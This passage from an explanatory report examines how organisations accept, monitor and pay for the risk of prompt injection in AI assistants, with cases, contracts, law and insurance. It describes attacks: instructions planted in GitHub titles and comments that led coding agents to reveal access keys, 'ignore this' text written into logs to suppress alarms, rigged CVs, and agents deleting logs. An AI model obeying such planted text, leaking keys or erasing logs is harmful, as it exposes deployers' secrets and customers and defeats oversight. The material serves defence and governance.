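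VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. One told the auditors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This leader had some support from the White House, which had told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But pushing the decision down is hard to reconcile with NIST's rule that a senior official must accept the risk personally. If every doctor is responsible for checking the output, nobody has to decide whether the risk across the whole health service is acceptable.

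In an earlier memo, VA OIG (2026) warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Formally accepting a risk is hard without a process for identifying it, so this case is close to tacit acceptance, even though the department did decide which category the tools belonged in.

The department also had little chance of learning from mistakes. Auditors found no mentions of AI in its reporting system for medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. But the system had no category for AI, and staff might have filed an AI mistake under the harm it caused, so the auditors could infer very little about how many mistakes there were. The health service has since agreed to produce guidance and update its reporting, with a target of April 2027.

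#### Rules that require a record

The OMB, the White House budget office, issued the rules on high-impact AI in April 2025. A copy in government records published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, requires agencies to arrange an independent review of high-impact uses before accepting the risk, though this copy may be a draft. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must also track and publicly disclose any waivers for systems that don't comply.

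These waivers could become one of the best public sources on formal risk acceptance. However, an agency needs a waiver only for a system it has classified as high-impact, so VA's chat tools would not have appeared among them.

#### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has been more open about its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. Its developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2024) wrote that no language model, including theirs, is immune to manipulation. They were discussing jailbreaking, which they had seen in internal tests. A public record from DSIT, the British technology ministry, adds that the chatbot makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, further calls to a language model check both the user's question and the answer. Those checks can fail in the same way as the chatbot, so its lack of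 tools for taking action is the stronger protection.

The government also released the chatbot in stages. Hersey (2025) reported that a public pilot began in October 2025, with warnings that answers might be wrong. daily.dev, a news site for developers, describes two public pilots in which accuracy rose from 76% to 90% and none of 508 adversarial attempts succeeded. If those attempts were typical and independent, the true success rate of attacks is probably below about 0.6%. Ordinary mistakes are likely to mislead far more people than attackers do, since one answer in ten is still inaccurate. The government plans to add the chatbot to its app and eventually to the whole website.

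Together these publications describe a known weakness, a limit on the tool's powers, the safeguards and some test results, which is much of what a good record needs. But they come from several places and different years, so a reader has to piece together the case for accepting the risk.

A general assessment of prompt injection is weaker evidence than an assessment of the particular system. Willison quotes a British minister, Lord Vallance, who told Parliament in 2024 that the government had assessed prompt injection as part of its framework for generative AI and was continually reviewing it. His statement shows that the government knew of the risk, but a framework can't show whether a particular system is safe enough to run.

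#### Private companies

Less is public about how companies make this decision. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This suggests that developers give little thought to formally accepting risk, but they may not see what their managers sign. The researchers also recruited partly through their own networks, so the sample may not be representative.

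Tacit acceptance is even harder to count because it leaves no record, and an employer that doesn't know about a tool can't report having accepted its risk. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of critical infrastructure, argues that researchers can't properly observe unapproved AI use through logs, surveys or incident data alone.

Companies also have reasons to keep formal records private. A list of known weaknesses would help attackers, and a customer's lawyer might use it as proof that the company knew about them. Listed companies describe risks to investors, but a general warning about AI doesn't show that anyone assessed a particular assistant. Public information therefore doesn't show whether most companies keep records or whether those records are good.

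### Widening access in stages

A company can accept the risk in stages. The six agencies recommend giving the system little access and autonomy at first, extending them as evaluations justify it, and taking them back after failures. Damianakis and Psounis advise keeping human approval for sensitive actions until tests show that the system meets a target, such as a low rate of unauthorised actions for each route of attack.

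The refund assistant might begin by drafting refunds for staff to approve. It could then pay refunds of up to £10 itself, and later up to £50. Before each new stage, the risk owner should review the results of the previous stage and decide whether to accept the larger worst-case loss.

Many companies already try the system on their own staff first, where mistakes do less harm. This is a good way to find ordinary errors, but it reveals much less about attacks. Employees have little reason to cheat the refund assistant, and a pilot with 500 friendly customers may not attract a single fraudster. A pilot without attacks is therefore no reason to raise the refund limit, and raising it on that basis is an early step in the normalisation of deviance. A company needs to attack the system deliberately before opening it to the public.

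### Logs and early warning

David C advises keeping enough logs to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. He adds that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal them early.

The software rejects any refund above £50 that the refund assistant requests. An honest customer might sometimes trigger a rejection, for example by asking for a refund on a sofa. But if the assistant suddenly requests dozens of large refunds, someone may be testing what it will do. The cap therefore helps staff detect possible attacks as well as blocking large refunds.

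The shop needs to know how many requests the software normally rejects before it can set the alarm. If the software rejects five a day on average and the rejections are independent, 15 or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 12 years. Real rejections come in clusters, because a bad batch of sofas produces many complaints at once, so false alarms would be more frequent. Even so, an alarm at 15 would take up little staff time.

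Failed calls won't reveal every attack. Someone who has practised on a copy may succeed at the first attempt, and a thief who uses only permitted lookups causes no failures. In a hypothetical example from the six agencies, an attacker approves payments under a procurement agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate. To catch this kind of attack, the shop has to compare its logs with something outside the system, such as the returned goods in its warehouse. It can also check a random sample of successful refunds by hand. Two teams in Pan and colleagues' study send answers with low confidence scores to experts and check a random share of the rest.

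An attacker who controls an agent may try to cover its tracks. The agencies advise denying agents write access to the logs and holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Damianakis and Psounis recommend logs that software can add to but not alter. The logs also need protection because they hold customers' messages and sometimes their personal details. They can grow very large, and the agencies warn that much of the content may be repetitive. If nobody reads the full logs, a few alarms that somebody answers are more useful.

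### Switching the assistant off

The company should be able to switch the assistant off without relying on the model to follow instructions. The model may not follow an instruction to stop issuing refunds, but it can't issue them once the company withdraws its credentials for the refund software. The company can also switch off refunds alone and leave parcel tracking running, so that an alarm doesn't shut down the whole service.

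It helps to work out in advance when to do this. The invented assistant saves about £550 a day, and an attack could cost £5,000 a day within the limits. Leaving these other costs aside, the shop should switch it off for the day if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that such an attack is under way:

$$\frac{550}{5{,}000} = 0.11$$

Without limits, the possible loss is far larger, so the sensible threshold is far lower. With or without limits, the shop should act on suspicion rather than wait for proof. The duty manager therefore needs the authority to switch off refunds at night without first finding the executive who approved the system.

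The sum assumes that employees can take over. At 200,000 chats a year, about 550 customers a day would need another way to get help. A company that has laid off its support staff may be unable to use the switch, and its worst case is then larger than its record suggests. A short planned shutdown on a quiet day would show whether the remaining staff can cope.

### Events that reopen the decision

An approval applies to the system that the risk owner reviewed. NIST lists events that can call for a new review, including significant changes to the system, new information about threats, and changes among suppliers. Damianakis and Psounis would treat a change to the model's instructions as seriously as any other change to live software.

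A new tool is the clearest reason to review the decision, because it directly changes the worst outcome an attacker could cause. If the shop lets the refund assistant change delivery addresses, an attacker could redirect parcels, and a £50 refund cap would not prevent this.

New data sources are easier to miss because adding one may look like a minor improvement to anyone who isn't thinking about injection. When VA's auditors did their work, neither chat tool could search the web, but the department has since turned on web search in one of them. This makes answers more current, but it also lets pages written by strangers reach a tool that staff use with patient information.

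A new model needs new tests, even if the vendor describes it as safer, because it may follow the shop's instructions differently or make different mistakes. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they kept older models running alongside new ones because the new ones had broken their agents. The record then has to cover both models. NIST warns that changes by outside suppliers can be hard to detect, and expects customers to make sure suppliers tell them about significant ones. Deployers can ask for this notice in their contracts.

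A company may also need to review its decision after an attack on another company, even if nothing has changed in its own deployment. After EchoLeak, any company whose assistant could load images from a list of approved domains had reason to check whether a service on that list would forward data elsewhere. A near miss in a company's own logs should prompt the same kind of check.

Under NIST's rules, a change of authorising official also prompts a review. The successor reads the papers and, if satisfied, signs a new decision. Companies could usefully copy this, because a risk may otherwise have no owner once the person responsible for it leaves.

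NIST tells agencies to reassess only the safeguards that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible. If the shop rewrites the assistant's greeting, it might rerun a short set of attacks in an afternoon. If it connects a new database, it should revise its description of the worst case and ask the risk owner to sign again.

The expiry date prompts a review that may find changes nobody had noticed. NIST allows an official to drop the date if monitoring is good enough to support continual review, but few companies new to language models are likely to meet that standard. For the refund assistant, six months seems more sensible than three years. The shop can also make the refund tool's credentials expire on the same day as the approval. The assistant then can't pay refunds after that day unless someone renews the approval, so the shop can't keep accepting the risk by default.

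## Who bears the loss: vendors, deployers, customers and insurers

A risk owner who approves an assistant accepts its risk for the company, but the company may not bear the whole loss if an attack succeeds. It might recover some of the loss from the vendor or an insurer, and its customers may suffer losses that nobody repays. Each party's share depends on contracts, laws and insurance policies, most of which were written without prompt injection in mind.

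### What vendors do with reports of flaws

Vendors can prevent some losses by fixing the flaws that outsiders report to them. Many publish a disclosure policy that sets out where to report a flaw, which flaws count and whether the vendor pays a reward, known as a bug bounty. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They took the vendors from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then looked for policies on bug bounty platforms, search engines and the vendors' own sites. The sample ranges from OpenAI and Google to small start-ups, but excludes companies that only install a chatbot on their website.

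The researchers found no public way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The study also reports that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time, but that figure is based on only 14 mentions in the policies, ten that accept reports and four that exclude them. Even if every mention comes from a different vendor, fewer than 4% of the vendors expressly invite reports of prompt injection.

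Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | How they treat reports of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | They explain how to report AI flaws, though eight of them only offer a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | They accept reports of security flaws but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no reporting channel, and seven refuse reports about AI |

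A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix an injection flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has such a policy, yet it has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. "Restrictive" is also too harsh a label for a start-up that has simply overlooked publishing an email address. The researchers collected the policies in 2025, and some vendors have probably changed theirs since. Their dates for older policies may also be unreliable, because they record one vendor as mentioning prompt injection in 2020, two years before the term existed.

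The way a researcher describes a flaw seems to affect whether the vendor will accept it. Policies accept AI flaws 91% of the time when they define them by their result, such as access to another customer's data, but accept jailbreaks in only three of 11 mentions. A researcher who can show that a planted email leaks customer records therefore has a better chance of having the report accepted than one who shows only that the model followed an outsider's instructions.

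Many products run on another company's model, so a researcher who finds a flaw may not know where to report it. Piao and colleagues recommend that sellers of such products either pass reports on to the model's vendor or name the AI services they depend on. Before buying, a deployer can ask the seller which AI services the product depends on.

### Three coding agents and no public warning

A vendor's policy of accepting reports of flaws doesn't ensure that deployers hear about them. In 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents read text that other users write on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, and they run on machines that hold passwords and access keys. Guan planted instructions in that text and got the agents to reveal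 the keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Where Guan planted the text | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | $100 | Blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of a problem report | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
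| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment in a problem report, invisible on the page | $500 | Classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation |

The first two attacks could start without any action by the victim, while the third needed a developer to assign the problem report to Copilot. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings but left the agent's tools unchanged, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with different text. The second claim is Guan's judgement, since Guan didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

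The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, the public reference number for a known vulnerability. Anthropic had rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and added a note to its documentation.

Companies learn about most software flaws from vulnerability scanners, which compare the software a company has installed with public records of flaws. If a flaw has no record, the scanner doesn't report it, even when the company is running an old and exposed version. The security team then has nothing to enter in its risk register, the list of known risks that managers review, and no deadline for an update. A company that has promised to review its approval after a relevant attack elsewhere will do so only if someone happens to read about the attack in the news.

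The vendors can partly defend withholding a CVE number, because a CVE record typically tells people which version to install, and GitHub had no fixed version to offer for what it considered a design limitation. But under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the lack of a fix is not a reason to withhold a number. The bodies that assign numbers, often the vendors themselves, should publish and number a flaw if others need to act on it or assess the risk. They may not refuse solely because the technology is AI, and they should assign a number when in doubt.

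Two other rules help vendors that would rather not classify a flaw as a vulnerability. One usually gives the vendor the first chance to decide, but if the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme has to judge whether it is a vulnerability. Under the other, getting past an "inherently imperfect" safeguard normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. A new wording that gets past a model's training fits that description well. A setup that leaves access keys within reach of an agent reading strangers' comments is much harder to excuse this way, since a company using it can remove the keys once it knows about the problem.

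Vendors have published comparable flaws since. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces a public advisory of 24 April about a different flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, which Google rated at the maximum severity. What appears to be the matching CVE record is dated 24 June in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database. A company whose scanner used only CVE records would have learned of the flaw two months late. In August, other researchers showed that attackers could use text planted on GitHub to take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic issued several patches before assigning a CVE number, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Anthropic had been able to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products since 28 July, according to Callahan (2026),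 in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to notify the authorities of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A researcher's demonstration, such as Guan's, doesn't trigger this duty, because no attacker has used the flaw yet. Makers must send the first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, whether or not the flaw has a CVE number, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Notifying the authorities doesn't make the flaw public, but the Act separately requires makers to inform affected users.

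### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

These decisions reflect a disagreement about who is responsible for injection. Some vendors say certain reports describe normal behaviour that the user has to manage. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues read, seven exclude some AI flaws because the model is behaving as expected, eight because the researcher can't show enough impact, and two because the vendor can't patch them. The travel company Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". OpenAI excludes model safety problems from its bug bounty because it can't fix them directly. These exclusions cover jailbreaks and false answers as well as injection, so they don't show that the same vendors would reject a report of customer data theft.

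In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker, who earns money by reporting flaws, argues that about 95% of the time the flaw is in what the application allows, and injection is only how the attack is delivered. In his example, an attacker could use a planted email to steal a login code through an image, an outgoing email or a web request. Each route needs a different fix, such as blocking outside images or asking the user before sending mail. Thacker complains that companies treat such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title, so they pay for one and leave the other flaws open.

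Thacker's 95% is an impression, but his argument fits the attacks on Copilot and Salesforce's sales agent, in which vendors closed the route by which data left, and it gives deployers something to fix. It works less well when the harm is the model's decision itself. Thacker's own exception is an assistant that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker can suppress an alarm by writing text into the logs that amounts to "ignore this", without needing an email tool or image to carry data out. The company can't prevent this without having a person read every log. The CV screener has the same weakness. For such systems, Thacker advises companies to reduce the risk with filters and training and accept what remains.

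Vulnerability catalogues allow for both views. The standard list of software weaknesses has an entry for prompt injection, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 published vulnerabilities that refer to it. The count does not include flaws filed under an ordinary category, as Thacker would prefer.

Who should pay for a loss also depends on where the flaw lies. A shop is at fault if it connects a model to its own refund software without setting a limit. If a vendor sells a finished agent whose default settings put access keys alongside text from strangers, the mistake is the vendor's, and every customer who keeps those settings is exposed in the same way. A vendor can fairly tell the shop that the result is "expected behaviour", but that is a poor answer to customers who bought the finished agent, because they didn't choose its design.

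### What the contracts cover

Vendors' standard terms mostly leave the loss with the deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers get the service "as is", without a warranty that its output is accurate. They must judge whether the output suits their purpose and when a person should review it, and they are responsible for all activity under their accounts. They must also tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them.

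Anthropic's terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. They also rule out compensation for indirect losses, including lost profits, goodwill and data. If a shop pays £20,000 a year for the model and an attack on its assistant leads to a leak that costs £1,000,000, the shop could recover at most £20,000 from Anthropic, or 2% of the loss. It would first have to show that Anthropic was legally at fault.

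The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover legal claims made against the other side. Anthropic promises to defend a customer against claims that the customer's authorised use of the service, or the output, infringes someone's intellectual property. This helps in a copyright suit, but it doesn't cover a claim by people whose addresses an attacker stole.

In return, the customer makes a promise that may matter more: it must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's "Inputs", meaning anything the customer or its users submit to the service. If a shop passes a courier's delivery note to the model, the note is an Input even if an attacker wrote it. If people harmed by the attack sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the shop must pay for its defence, without a cap. There are exceptions, such as when Anthropic itself broke the law, and a court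 or arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly. Still, a deployer's lawyer should review the clause before the assistant starts reading strangers' text.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, are more explicit about agents and make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do and share on their behalf. Customers must set limits, supervise agents in proportion to the possible consequences, monitor their accounts for wrong payments and raise any they find with their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the new responsibilities for agents to 30 September. Customers also bear the risk of using apps that connect ChatGPT to other services, and none of OpenAI's indemnities covers its test versions.

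For business customers, OpenAI's indemnity for output likewise covers intellectual property claims. It lapses if the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features. In its *Business terms*, OpenAI also promises to maintain a security programme that protects the service, so a customer might have a claim if someone broke into OpenAI's own systems. That promise would help little after a prompt injection, which doesn't require a break-in. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* quotes a clause from the agreement that excludes indirect damages on both sides.

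Neither company's indemnity for output would cover a successful injection. These are standard terms, but large customers often negotiate their own. A bank may get a higher liability cap for security failures, while a small shop will probably have to accept the published terms. A deployer with any bargaining power could also ask for terms that are easier for the vendor to grant than money, such as prompt notice of security fixes.

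Vendors have a reasonable case for their position. Anthropic can't see whether a customer has capped its refunds, and it may charge a few pence for a conversation in which the customer's software gives away £2,000. If it had to cover such losses, it would have to inspect every deployment or raise its prices for careful customers too. The case is weaker for finished agents, whose tools and default settings the vendor chose. If customers bear the losses from those agents, the vendor has less reason to choose safer defaults, although it would also lose sales if it became known for leaks.

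### A chatbot's wrong answer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A contract with the vendor doesn't limit what a deployer owes its own customers. The best-known case on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. It concerned an ordinary wrong answer rather than an attack.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site where the airline's stated policy was not to reduce fares after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

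Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about CA$812, including interest and fees.

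The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but it applies ordinary negligence law, and other courts may well find it persuasive. How far it extends to attacks depends on who brings the claim. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the answer. A customer who tricked a bot into offering a discount knew the offer wasn't genuine, so their claim should fail.

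An innocent customer is in a much stronger position. Suppose a stranger plants text in a product review that makes a shop's chatbot falsely tell a customer that a sofa has a ten-year guarantee. The customer has relied on the shop's website, as Moffatt did, and has no way of knowing about the review. The shop could argue that it took reasonable care and that a criminal caused the error. That defence would be difficult if the shop let its chatbot read unchecked reviews after security agencies had warned about this risk. A notice that answers may be wrong would help the shop a little, but less if the chatbot was there to answer that sort of question.

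### What the law requires before anything goes wrong

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the rule that most closely addresses prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err. The Article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a CV with hidden instructions fits that description. The safeguards must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risk, so high-risk systems aren't illegal just because no defence stops every injection.

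The Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, so Article 15 covers the CV screener but usually not a shop's refund assistant. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An employer that builds its own screener on a bought model is probably its provider. An employer that buys a finished product has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, arranging human oversight and keeping the logs.

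As originally passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Employers can check the consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their system. Regulators can fine a provider that breaches Article 15, but the fine would not compensate a rejected candidate, who would need another legal claim, perhaps under discrimination law.

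#### Data protection law

A refund assistant that isn't high-risk still handles personal data, so it is covered by Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. The regulation puts the main duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, normally the deployer. Under Article 32, that organisation must have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. It must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Those people can claim compensation under Article 82.

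In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful theft doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove it was adequate. The court also ruled that the fear that someone will misuse stolen data can count as harm. If a company's assistant leaked customer records, the outcome could therefore depend on how well the company had documented its security before the attack. Evidence that ordinary code restricted each customer to their own orders would help much more than an instruction telling the model to keep records private.

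The vendor usually processes the data on the deployer's behalf. It has its own security duties under the regulation, and a victim may be able to claim against it if it breached them. But it isn't obvious that a vendor breaches those duties when its model follows a planted instruction through a tool the deployer connected.

#### US consumer protection and European product liability

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. A company that falsely advertises its assistant as secure against manipulation risks a charge of deception. Even without a false promise, poor security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the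 commission can use this power against companies with weak computer security.

Customers can't sue under the federal Act themselves, but many states' consumer laws let them sue. Every state also requires companies to notify people after certain data breaches, which is how the public learned the number of accounts involved in Meta's case.

A new European directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless, and weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. The directive is only a limited way around vendors' liability caps, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, mainly injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It doesn't let a shop recover refunds or a customer claim merely because an attacker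 read their address.

### Whether insurance covers an attack

A deployer that can't recover a loss from the vendor may turn to its insurer, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, the basic business cover for claims over injury, property damage and certain other harms such as libel. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for these claims when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. It is for other policies, including those that cover directors and professional mistakes.

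The Verisk exclusion removes little cover for losses from prompt injection. An unearned refund isn't an injury or damage to property, so a general liability policy wouldn't have paid for it anyway, and many such policies already exclude leaks of personal data. Berkley's wording is more serious because it applies to professional liability cover, which a company might claim on after its assistant gave a client harmful advice.

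Cyber and crime insurance are the relevant policies for stolen data and money. Cover often depends on someone gaining unauthorised access to a computer system. In a prompt injection, the attacker may only send an email, and the assistant then uses access that the company gave it, so it is unclear whether this counts as unauthorised access. Insurers and their customers have had a similar dispute over employees tricked by fake emails into sending money. American appeals courts, ruling on differently worded policies, refused cover to the oil company Apache in 2016 and allowed it for the software company Medidata in 2018. A deployer would do better to settle the question with its insurer before an attack.

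Some insurers now cover AI explicitly in their policies. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition introduced wording that counts a security failure caused by AI as an insured event. In 2025 Armilla, which assesses AI models, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when a model performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. That cover suits a gradual decline in accuracy more clearly than it suits an attack, because a model that obeys a planted instruction once may still answer ordinary questions as well as before.

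Even good cover leaves part of the loss with the company. If the policy pays only for losses above £25,000, attackers could take the refund assistant's full £5,000 daily limit on five successive days and the company would have no claim. Insurance is more useful against a larger loss, such as the theft of the whole customer database. Insurers may ask what the assistant can access before they quote a price, and charging less for tighter limits would reward companies for safeguards that reduce everybody's losses. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few confirmed losses from injection. They may therefore charge careful and careless companies much the same, or exclude the risk because they can't price it.

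### Do the people who decide also pay?

The answer differs by type of loss, and it is most nearly yes for the least harmful type.

| Loss | Who suffers it first | What they are likely to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned refunds | The deployer | Little from the vendor, and nothing from an insurer if the losses stay below the policy's threshold |
| Stolen customer records | The customers | Compensation from the deployer in some countries, if they learn of the theft and can show harm |
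| An interview lost to a rigged CV | The rejected candidate | Probably nothing, because the candidate won't find out |

The deployer's share of the loss from stolen records depends heavily on whether anyone notices the theft. If nobody does, the company has nothing to report and nobody sues. The law requires adequate security, but regulators usually check it only after a problem comes to light. The rejected candidate has to rely on the employer to act voluntarily, or on a regulator that inspects the screener without waiting for a complaint.

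Gains and losses can also fall to different people within the deploying company. The head of customer service may get credit for this year's savings, while the cost of a leak two years later falls on the legal department's budget, the shareholders and perhaps a successor. The company could partly correct this by charging the uninsured part of any leak to the department that asked for the assistant, and by including that possible charge when it compares the savings with the risk. The shop's assistant saves £200,000 a year. If the department that asked for it had to bear the first £250,000 of a leak, the department's head would have a strong personal reason to ask whether the assistant needs to search customer records.
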